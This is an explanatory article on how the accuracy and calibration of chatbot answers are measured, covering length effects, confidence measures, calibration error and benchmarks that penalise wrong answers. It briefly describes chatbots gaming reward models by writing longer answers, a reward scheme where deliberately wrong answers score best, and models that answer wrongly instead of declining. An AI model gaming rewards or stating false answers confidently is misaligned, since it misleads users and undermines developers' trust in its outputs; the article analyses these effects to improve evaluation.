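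| Claims in the answer | True claims, disease A | True claims, disease B | Precision for A | Precision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 6.75 | 95% | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 10.75 | 95% | 54% |

With 20 claims each, the answers look equally thorough, but about one claim is false for disease A and about nine are false for disease B, so a reader can't tell from their length which is more accurate. If the reader requested five claims about disease B instead of 20, a much larger share of the claims would be true, but the answer would leave out about six true ones.

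If the model stopped when its reliable facts ran out, it would make 20 claims about disease A and five about disease B, and length would indicate coverage. Length could be misleading if the model stopped too late on B, making 20 claims about A and 10 about B. The longer answer would be more accurate, but asking for more about B would still make the answer about B less accurate. So longer answers can be more accurate when comparing across diseases, even if requesting more detail about one disease makes that answer less accurate. Zhao and colleagues varied the length while keeping the subject fixed, so their results apply only to choosing between shorter and longer answers about the same subject.

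### Comparing answers from different models

The same caution applies to trusting the longest of several chatbots' replies to a question. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that models that wrote longer answers to legal research questions tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to stronger models also writing more. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, averaging about 2,320 words.

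The scoring may also have contributed. An answer passed only if it included every point on a list, and a longer answer is more likely to include them all. Another model's answer could be just as precise and still fail for leaving out a minor point.

*Beyond Questions* scored precision and completeness separately, which made the trade-off between them easier to see. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 82.7%, but gave only 8.9% of the facts in the reference material. Gemini 3 Flash gave the most facts, 34.9%, but its precision was 39.3%. Some models did better than others on both measures. GPT-5.4, for example, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on precision (67.1% to 64.8%) and completeness (26.4% to 12.4%). Across the 20 models, the number of statements per subject had almost no correlation (0.06) with a combined score for precision and completeness.

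These precision figures are probably too low, especially for models that give many details. The reference material for each subject consisted of its Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. In a check on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained only 55% of the information in 50 documents, so a true but obscure statement could easily lack support in the reference material.

### How training and grading can reward length

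Post-training may be one reason chatbots write so much. Developers often train a reward model, a separate program that learns from human choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people choose the longer answer even slightly more often, the reward model can learn to score answers higher just for being longer, and the chatbot can then raise its score by writing more.

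This can happen even when raters dislike errors, because they don't notice them all. Suppose a rater catches one false claim in ten. By the earlier figures for biographies, the 100-word answer contains 12 claims, and the rater notices an error about once in 15 such answers. The 500-word answer contains 60 claims, and the rater notices about one error in every two answers. The rater may well think the longer answer's extra information outweighs the errors they notice, although it contains nearly six false claims.

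There is some evidence for this effect in older models. Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising for length was a significant factor in training from human preferences, according to Zhang and colleagues' study of verbosity. Developers also use language models as judges, which is cheaper than paying people. Such judges favoured longer answers in a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Zhao and colleagues. But Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when judging how faithful and complete they were. All this work predates current chatbots, so it doesn't establish how strongly today's reward models and judges favour length.

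Current models still write at length. In *Legal Research Bench*, the experts' reference answers averaged 536 words, and only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less. Much of the extra text was headings, background the question didn't require, and explanations of undisputed legal points. This style could come from training that rewards thorough-looking answers or from imitating legal memos, but the benchmark doesn't test the cause.

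Automated grading can also penalise length. *The Illusion of Progress* examined ROUGE, an older measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. Replies of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the usual pass mark, even when they were correct. Factual precision doesn't measure completeness, so an answer can score well by making only a few safe claims. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend measures that combine precision with completeness. An extra paragraph about a rare disease would then gain credit for each relevant true fact and lose credit for each false one.

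## How calibration is measured

The length of an answer is a poor guide to its accuracy, so researchers have looked for a more direct signal in confidence figures. They test these figures by collecting one for each answer to a large set of questions, grading the answers, and comparing the figures with the grades. The result depends heavily on where the figures come from.

### The probability of a wording

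A language model computes a probability for every token, so one measure of its confidence is the probability of the answer it wrote. This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. If an answer has five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, that wording has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

That figure isn't the probability that the answer is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to express a claim, so if a claim has many possible wordings, each may have a low probability. Here are some invented figures for the question "What is the most populous country in North America?"

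| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.45 |
| USA | 0.25 |
| United States of America | 0.15 |
| Canada | 0.05 |
| Anything else | 0.10 |

The likeliest wording, "United States", has a probability of only 0.45, but the probabilities of all the wordings for that country total 0.85. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how this can distort multiple-choice tests. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if the test lists the rarer "U.S. of A." instead, "Canada" has the higher probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect by subtracting the probability of the listed wording from the total for that wording and its synonyms. If the test lists only "United States", the difference here is 0.40.

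Adding up the synonyms is practical for a country. A claim about how to treat a disease has far too many paraphrases to list.

Long wordings also have lower probabilities just because they contain more tokens. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, but the average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence has 11 routine tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and a gene name with a probability of 0.3. The geometric mean is 0.90, which is high even though the model had very low confidence in the gene name.

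Even the total of 0.85 for the United States is only the probability that the model gives that answer. If most of the training text repeats a mistake, the model may give the mistake a probability of 0.85 too. Thinking probably causes a further problem, because a model that has settled on a gene in its thinking is likely to repeat it in its final answer with a probability close to 1, however doubtful the choice was.

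### Asking the model for a number

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, even if the company doesn't reveal token probabilities. The percentage it states also applies to the claim rather than to one wording of it. But the model generates that percentage like the rest of its answer, so it may just produce a figure that people typically write in that position. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that calibration changes with the wording of the request.

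The confidence figures that models state also tend to cluster. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters stated nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked simply for a percentage. They did so whether or not they were right, so such figures can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers with access to token probabilities can get a finer figure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a confidence figure with "0." and then averages the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, the confidence is (0.6 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.85) + (0.1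 × 0.55) = 0.88.

Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. Different wordings of an answer don't compete for probability, because the model judges only the wording it is shown. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes the 2022 study that introduced this kind of self-assessment, in which Kadavath and colleagues found that sufficiently large models could predict to some extent which of their answers were right. However, the model checks the answer with the same knowledge it used to write it, so if it learned the wrong gene for a disease, it will probably call that gene true.

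### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives each answer. If it names GFAP as the gene behind Alexander disease in seven of ten answers, its confidence in GFAP is 70%. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, but the model has to generate ten answers instead of one, and a person or a program has to decide which answers are the same.

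Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates that decision. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two of them if each implies the other. "Prednisone" implies "a steroid", but "a steroid" doesn't imply "prednisone", so these would go in separate groups. The method then adds up the probability of the answers in each group and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

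If three groups of answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and 2.30 when ten equally likely answers all differ in meaning. If the method compared wordings instead of meanings, ten equally likely phrasings of one correct answer would also score 2.30.

Entropy can rank answers from most to least doubtful, but it can't be checked directly for calibration because it isn't a probability. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts entropy into a confidence figure that equals 1 when the entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as the entropy rises. The choice of conversion affects how well calibrated the model appears.

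Agreement among a model's answers does not show whether they are accurate if the model makes the same mistake every time or if the question has many right answers. A model asked ten times to name one symptom of lupus could give ten different correct answers, and its semantic entropy would be as high as if it were guessing.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Once every answer has a confidence figure and a grade, the usual next step is to sort the answers into ranges of confidence, called bins. This invented example has 1,000 answers:

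| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 5 points too low |
| 65% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 9 points too high |
| 75% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 13 points too high |
| 85% | 200 | 146 | 73% | 12 points too high |
| 95% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 15 points too high |

A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Here the first point is slightly above the diagonal and the other four are below it, so the model is overconfident in those four bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) warns that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. A reader could easily give the 55% bin as much attention as the 95% bin, which has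 12 times as many answers.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For the table, this is 0.05 × 5 + 0.05 × 9 + 0.10 × 13 + 0.20 × 12 + 0.60 × 15, or 13.4 percentage points. The formula uses the absolute size of each gap, so underconfidence in one bin can't cancel overconfidence in another. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (15 points here), which may suit high-risk uses better.

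### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and its grade:

Brier score = average of (confidence − grade)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and that answer's grade, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total before averaging if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

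Exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of s, the expected score is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier score is lowest (best) when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 90% gives 0.33. The 0.24 depends only on that chance, so no choice of confidence can remove it.

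The Brier score mixes calibration with how predictable the grades are. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) note that a score of 0.15 could be nearly the best possible on one task and poor on another. Their formula sums over every possible outcome, which doubles the score when answers are simply right or wrong, so Brier scores from different papers aren't directly comparable unless the papers use the same formula.

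### Calibrated but useless, or overconfident but useful

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. The detector scores in *The Illusion of Progress* have the same meaning. Suppose three right answers have confidence of 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 90% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in four, equal confidence in one and lower confidence in one, so AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6, or 0.75.

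Only the order of the figures matters. Halving every confidence figure would ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated model without changing its AUROC. Two invented models that each get 70 of 100 questions right show how far the measures can disagree:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in its 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence in its 30 wrong answers | 70% | 90% |
| ECE, with one bin per confidence level | 0 points | 27.7 points |
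| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model A's stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check, as with the earlier model that always states 60%. Model B is badly overconfident, but someone who knew its pattern of errors could find every error by checking the answers with a stated confidence below 95%. Model A still has a slightly better Brier score, so the score isn't a reliable way to choose a model for deciding which answers to check.

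Model B would also be easy to fix with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence figure with the share of answers at that level that were right in an earlier test. Binning would change 99% to 100% and 90% to 0%, giving model B perfect calibration and discrimination if new questions resembled those in the test. It would leave model A's 70% unchanged.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They compared its stated confidence with a constant, the single figure that scored best on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the constant had a calibration error of 8.5 points, compared with 19.0 for the stated confidence, although their Brier scores were nearly equal. The constant's error was low because GPT-3's accuracy on these questions was close to its accuracy in training. On another set, where GPT-3 was right much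 more often, the constant's error was 31.1 points, compared with 16.4 for the stated confidence.

### How pooling hides overconfidence about rare conditions

A model can also appear well calibrated because errors in one group of questions offset errors in another. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions and states 80% confidence in every answer.

| Conditions | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
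|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 765 | 85% | 5 points too low |
| Rare | 100 | 35 | 35% | 45 points too high |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) for all 1,000 answers is zero. But someone who asks only about rare conditions and trusts the 80% confidence figure would expect 20 wrong answers in 100 and get 65. Histogram binning wouldn't help, because 80% already matches the accuracy of the pooled answers.

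Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the hidden part of the error the grouping loss. They divide the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The score here is 0.16. The calibration loss is zero, and the grouping loss is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45², or 0.0225. The remaining 0.1375 is what the chatbot would score if it stated 85% for common conditions and 35% for rare ones. The grouping loss figure assumes that every answer within a group has the same chance of being right. If some rare conditions are much harder than others, the grouping loss is larger, so splitting answers into groups gives only a minimum value for it.

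Calibration by group requires confidence to match accuracy within each group as well as overall:

P(right | confidence = p, group = g) = p

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, apply a version of this requirement in which groups can overlap, so one question could count as both "rare disease" and "children's medicine". Their motivating example is a model that is perfectly calibrated overall but underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for mathematical theorems. They form groups by clustering similar questions or by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

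However, their definition allows larger gaps in smaller groups. The average squared gap in a group can be as large as α divided by the group's share of all answers, where α is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. With α = 0.01, the typical gap can reach about 14 points in a group with half the answers, 32 points in a group with a tenth of them, and 100 points, the largest gap possible, in a group with 1%. A system could therefore pass this test while being severely overconfident about rare diseases, unless the researcher chose a much smaller α or included more questions about them.

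In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. Overall, the model's confidence was close to its accuracy, but calibration was worse for people whom few other Wikipedia pages link to. It was satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for nearly all Indian and Chinese people. They propose recalibrating each group separately, which requires enough graded answers in every group.

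Groups that are too broad can also mislead. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its average accuracy on each type of arithmetic problem. They acknowledge that this could teach it to give low confidence for 10 × 10 = 100, because it gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

### Selective accuracy and its ceiling

A hospital might use a model's answer only when the model's confidence is high and send the other cases to a specialist. The important measure is then selective accuracy, the share of the used answers that are right. It usually rises as the hospital uses a smaller share of the answers, provided that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

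Even perfect discrimination has a limit. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use the following ceiling to check whether a target is achievable:

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

Here p is the model's accuracy on all cases and c is the share of cases answered. Out of N cases, the model gets pN right and the system keeps cN of its answers. At most pN of the kept answers can be right, so their accuracy is at most pN ÷ cN, or p ÷ c, and it cannot exceed 1.

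The best of eight small models that Jiang and colleagues tested ranked the correct diagnosis first in 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. At that rate, it would get 46 of 1,000 such cases right. If it gave only 100 of its answers and withheld the rest, at most 46 of those 100 could be right, so its selective accuracy, the share of given answers that are right, couldn't exceed 46%. To reach 80% while still answering 10% of cases, a model would need an accuracy of at least 8% on all cases.

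Better confidence figures can't raise this ceiling because they don't change the answers. The hospital would have to use a more accurate model, have the model answer a smaller share of questions, or lower its target. It could also accept a list of five diagnoses instead of one, in which case p becomes the share of lists that contain the right diagnosis. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that the hospital will meet its target, because the confidence figures must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

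Ties in confidence can prevent a system from keeping exactly 10% of its answers. If a model gives 90% of its answers a confidence of 95% and the rest a lower confidence, any threshold that keeps the most confident answers keeps at least 90% of all answers. Choosing randomly among the tied answers would reduce the share to 10%, but it wouldn't make the kept answers more accurate.

### Bins and sample size

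ECE can change substantially with the choice of bins. Suppose one wide bin contains 100 answers with 82% confidence, of which 92 are right, and 100 with 98% confidence, of which 88 are right. Both levels are off by 10 points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so its gap is zero.

Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a bin holds only 20 answers, each with an 80% chance of being right, the percentage of right answers will typically differ from 80% by about 7 points through chance alone. ECE ignores the direction of gaps, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling out. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with samples of 200 answers and 15 bins, and the standard method consistently gave a large calibration error.

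Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. They also recommend adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. They compared their measure with the standard ECE by checking which of three recalibration methods scored best under each for ten image-recognition models. The best method matched the one found with a more careful estimate for three models under the standard ECE and for seven under their measure.

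*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that even with the best number of bins, the error from binning shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted function that predicts accuracy from confidence. To measure the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, this function only has to identify where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident, which is easier than estimating accuracy exactly.

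The main difficulty in measuring calibration for rare diseases is small sample sizes. If 35 of 100 answers are right, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 26% to 44%. That is narrow enough to establish a 45-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but not a 5-point gap. Jiang and colleagues estimate that certifying 80% accuracy on the most confident tenth of answers would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases. They add that patients with the same disease aren't independent tests of the model, so the effective sample is even smaller.

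### Grading errors and refusals

A faulty grader can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If a model is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence, but the grader marks one right answer in 20 as wrong, the measured accuracy is about 90%.

Grading errors can also make a confidence measure look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* tested a measure based on token probabilities on one set of answers from Mistral 7B. The measure's AUROC was 0.852 when the answers were graded with ROUGE and 0.584 when another language model graded them by meaning. The paper reports this as a 45.9% fall, but that is the difference divided by the lower score. Measured from 0.852, the fall is 31%.

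Length probably explains part of the difference. Many confidence measures vary with length, as ROUGE does, so the two can correlate for reasons unrelated to truth. When the researchers repeated sentences within the answers, AUROC under ROUGE rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964, although the facts hadn't changed. Semantic entropy also correlated with length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral.

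Refusals raise a different problem, because "I don't know" makes no claim that could be right or wrong. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and gets 10 wrong, with an average confidence of 80% in the answers it gives. Its accuracy is 83% if the researcher leaves out refusals and 50% if they count as wrong, so the model looks either slightly underconfident or very overconfident. Leaving them out is the fairer test of calibration, but it rewards a model that answers only easy questions. Researchers therefore need to report the share of questions the model answered alongside its accuracy.

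### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A single confidence figure is hard to interpret for a long answer because it could refer to each claim or to the whole answer. In the earlier example of 30 independent claims, "95% confident" would be correct for each claim but far too high for the whole answer, which had only a 21% chance of containing no errors.

Alternatively, a researcher can split the answer into claims, as FActScore does, and attach a confidence figure to each. The researcher can then grade the claims and calculate ECE, the Brier score and AUROC as for short answers.

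Confidence figures for individual claims can come from repeated answers. SelfCheckGPT, the method that Chen and colleagues used for birth dates, generates several more answers to the same question and uses another model to estimate how strongly each one contradicts a sentence. Confidence in the sentence is 1 minus the average contradiction score. This works less well for a detail that the other answers don't mention, because the formula compares only support with contradiction and ignores the neutral option. An answer that omits the detail can therefore count as either.

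Individual claims can also be assessed by how they are hedged. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) gives the example of an answer that flatly states Barack Obama is an American politician, then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." The paper rates how decisively the model expresses each claim and compares this with the model's internal confidence in it. This tests whether the wording reflects the model's confidence, but not whether that confidence is justified, so a model that is internally certain of a wrong birth year and states it flatly would pass.

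Claims from the same answer also aren't independent. A hundred answers with 30 claims each provide 3,000 grades, but if the model confuses one disease with another, a dozen claims in an answer may be wrong for that one reason. The results are therefore less certain than they would be with 3,000 separate questions.

Pooling claims can hide errors in the same way as pooling diseases. A description of a rare disorder may include only one dose among many safe statements, such as that the disorder is inherited and that patients should see a specialist. If the model is well calibrated on the safe statements and overconfident about doses, the overconfidence will hardly affect the pooled ECE. To find it, a researcher would have to grade the doses separately, which would take hundreds of long answers because each contains only one dose.

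## How well calibrated current models are

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to the letter it picks. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on such questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but much less closely after post-training.

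Later work has mostly confirmed both findings and extended them to questions that are not multiple-choice. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. In each experiment, the model answered every question 50 times, and software grouped the answers by meaning. The most common meaning counted as the model's answer, and its share of the 50 answers counted as the model's confidence.

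Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments. This held for mathematics, trivia and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI chose because its models often got them wrong. Even models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were well calibrated. Such a model gets most hard questions wrong, but its 50 answers to each one also differ in meaning, so its confidence is low. Earlier studies had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend when they measured calibration on the meanings of answers.

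Post-trained models were often overconfident, but this depended on the kind of post-training. One comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example responses, and one also trained on preference pairs. Only the third was badly calibrated. Training on example responses uses the same objective as pretraining, whereas preference training has no penalty for putting too much probability on the preferred answers.

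Probabilities can be useful even when they are overconfident in this way. Plaut and colleagues (2025), cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, found that chatbots' probabilities on multiple-choice questions were miscalibrated but still predicted which answers were right.

### Why pretraining can calibrate a model

Take a group of questions on which a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining penalises the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model lowered its favourite to 60% and raised the alternatives in proportion, its average penalty would change by

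0.6 × ln(0.7/0.6) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ −0.023

Pretraining should therefore remove the overconfidence if the model can learn the adjustment, as in OpenAI's argument about miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would improve its predictions. They assume, with only partial proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

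To make the adjustment, a model needs an internal estimate of the distribution of its answers before it generates the first token. A model could plausibly have one for a question about the capital of France, but this is much less plausible for a long calculation. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution from the question alone. The models were better calibrated where the add-on's predictions were more accurate.

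The theory also requires the test questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the theory to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model may have learned those misconceptions from many documents.

### What thinking does to confidence

Step-by-step reasoning should disrupt this mechanism, because a model that needs to work through a problem can't predict its answer in advance. On mathematics problems, base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. Their most common answer to a school-level problem was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts produced a different answer. Post-trained models that reasoned this way were underconfident on school-level problems and overconfident on competition problems.

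It is less clear how thinking affects confidence on factual questions, where a model can often predict its answer without working it out first. Stated confidence may also behave differently from agreement among repeated answers. *Reasoning models better express their confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which Nakkiran and colleagues also cite, reaches a favourable conclusion about stated confidence.

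### Benchmarks that score refusals

Results from the main public tests of factual knowledge don't usually include a calibration error. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, was an exception. Its developers asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer and found that the models of early 2025 were severely overconfident. But a hard test almost guarantees a large calibration error. A model that states 90% confidence throughout and gets 5% of the questions right is 85 points off. If a later model still states 90% but gets 60% right, the gap shrinks to 30 points, though the later model is no better at recognising its mistakes. Among the overconfident models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration error had little relationship with accuracy beyond this effect.

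Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now uses a revised set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. The company scores only whether the answers are right, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, corrected wrong labels in SimpleQA, removed duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in September 2025, with an F1 score of 55.6%. F1 combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right:

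F1 = 2 × right answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

Google DeepMind (2025) later reported an accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. If the Gemini 2.5 Pro accuracy and its earlier F1 score come from the same run, the model attempted about 96% of the questions and got more than 40% of them wrong. F1 does little to discourage guessing. Declining a question scores slightly better than answering it wrongly, but a guess raises F1 on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score, or 28% here.

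In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test for Artificial Analysis that penalised wrong answers more heavily than refusals. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and they told models that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and a refusal or a partly right answer scored 0. The net score is the average of these points, multiplied by 100.

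They also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. This rate is easy to misread. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* covered a model that had a rate of 91% but was the most accurate tested at the time. This means that when Gemini 3 Flash didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one.

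| Measure | Refusal compared with a wrong answer | When a guess improves the score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No difference | Whenever it could be right |
| F1 | Slightly better | Chance of being right above half the current F1 |
| Net score | 1 point better | Chance of being right above 50% |
| Hallucination rate | Better | Never |

The hallucination rate rises slightly when a model replaces a refusal with a right answer, because the number of questions it didn't get right falls while the number of wrong answers stays the same. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. It is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

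### Which model looks reliable

Accuracy and either of the other two AA-Omniscience figures are enough to calculate how often a model was wrong. The 2025 rows below come from Jackson and colleagues. The later rows come from leaderboards that Artificial Analysis published in April and September 2026, and from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of November 2026. The figures are rounded, and many are calculated from the published ones.

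| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Right as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 42% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 54% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 74% |
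| Claude Fable 5.1 | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Nov 2026 (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 93% |

In the 2025 test of 36 models, GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower net score, because it was wrong on nearly half the questions. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

Claude Fable 5.1 has a much higher net score than Claude 4.1 Opus, and most of the improvement seems to come from greater knowledge. On the original questions, it was right nearly twice as often. But when it didn't give the right answer, it declined less often than the older model, giving a wrong answer about 73% of the time, compared with 49%. So a user who asks Fable 5.1 about something outside its knowledge may be more likely to get a false answer than before.

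Gemini 4 Carbon differs sharply from the others. It got fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but was wrong on only about 5%. Carbon scores higher than Fable if a wrong answer loses more than about half the points a right one earns. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the test might deduct 0.5 points for a wrong answer instead of 1, and the two models would then score almost the same. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate in November, at 4%. Since its net score was outside the top three, it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

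Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores aren't comparable with those from earlier versions. Memorisation doesn't appear to be a large problem. It should raise scores on the published questions, but across 86 models, net scores on those questions were on average 0.2 points lower than on the private ones.

In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in three of the six fields (law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences), GPT-5.1 did best in business, and Grok 4 did best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital or law firm therefore can't assume that the overall leader is best for its own questions. The charts of scores by field are rescaled separately for each one, so readers can use them to compare models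 within health or law, but not to tell whether models are more reliable in one than in the other.

None of these scores strictly measures calibration, because the models don't attach confidence percentages to their answers. Carbon's results are good evidence that it can distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones. But they don't show how many of the declined questions it would have answered correctly, so it could also be declining too often.

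### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers can also reward accurate confidence directly. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT note that rewarding a model only for right answers often worsens calibration. In their alternative, the model thinks, answers and then states a confidence q. The reward includes a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. As with the Brier score itself, the best q is p, the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², so the model still gets more reward for answers that are more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that this training improved both accuracy and calibration.

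*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the size of the penalty matters. A logarithmic penalty, which is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, also favours stating the true chance of being right, but it has no upper limit. A model with an even chance of being right could expect a score of at best 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, whereas it would score 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. With these weights, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, but it never does with the Brier penalty.

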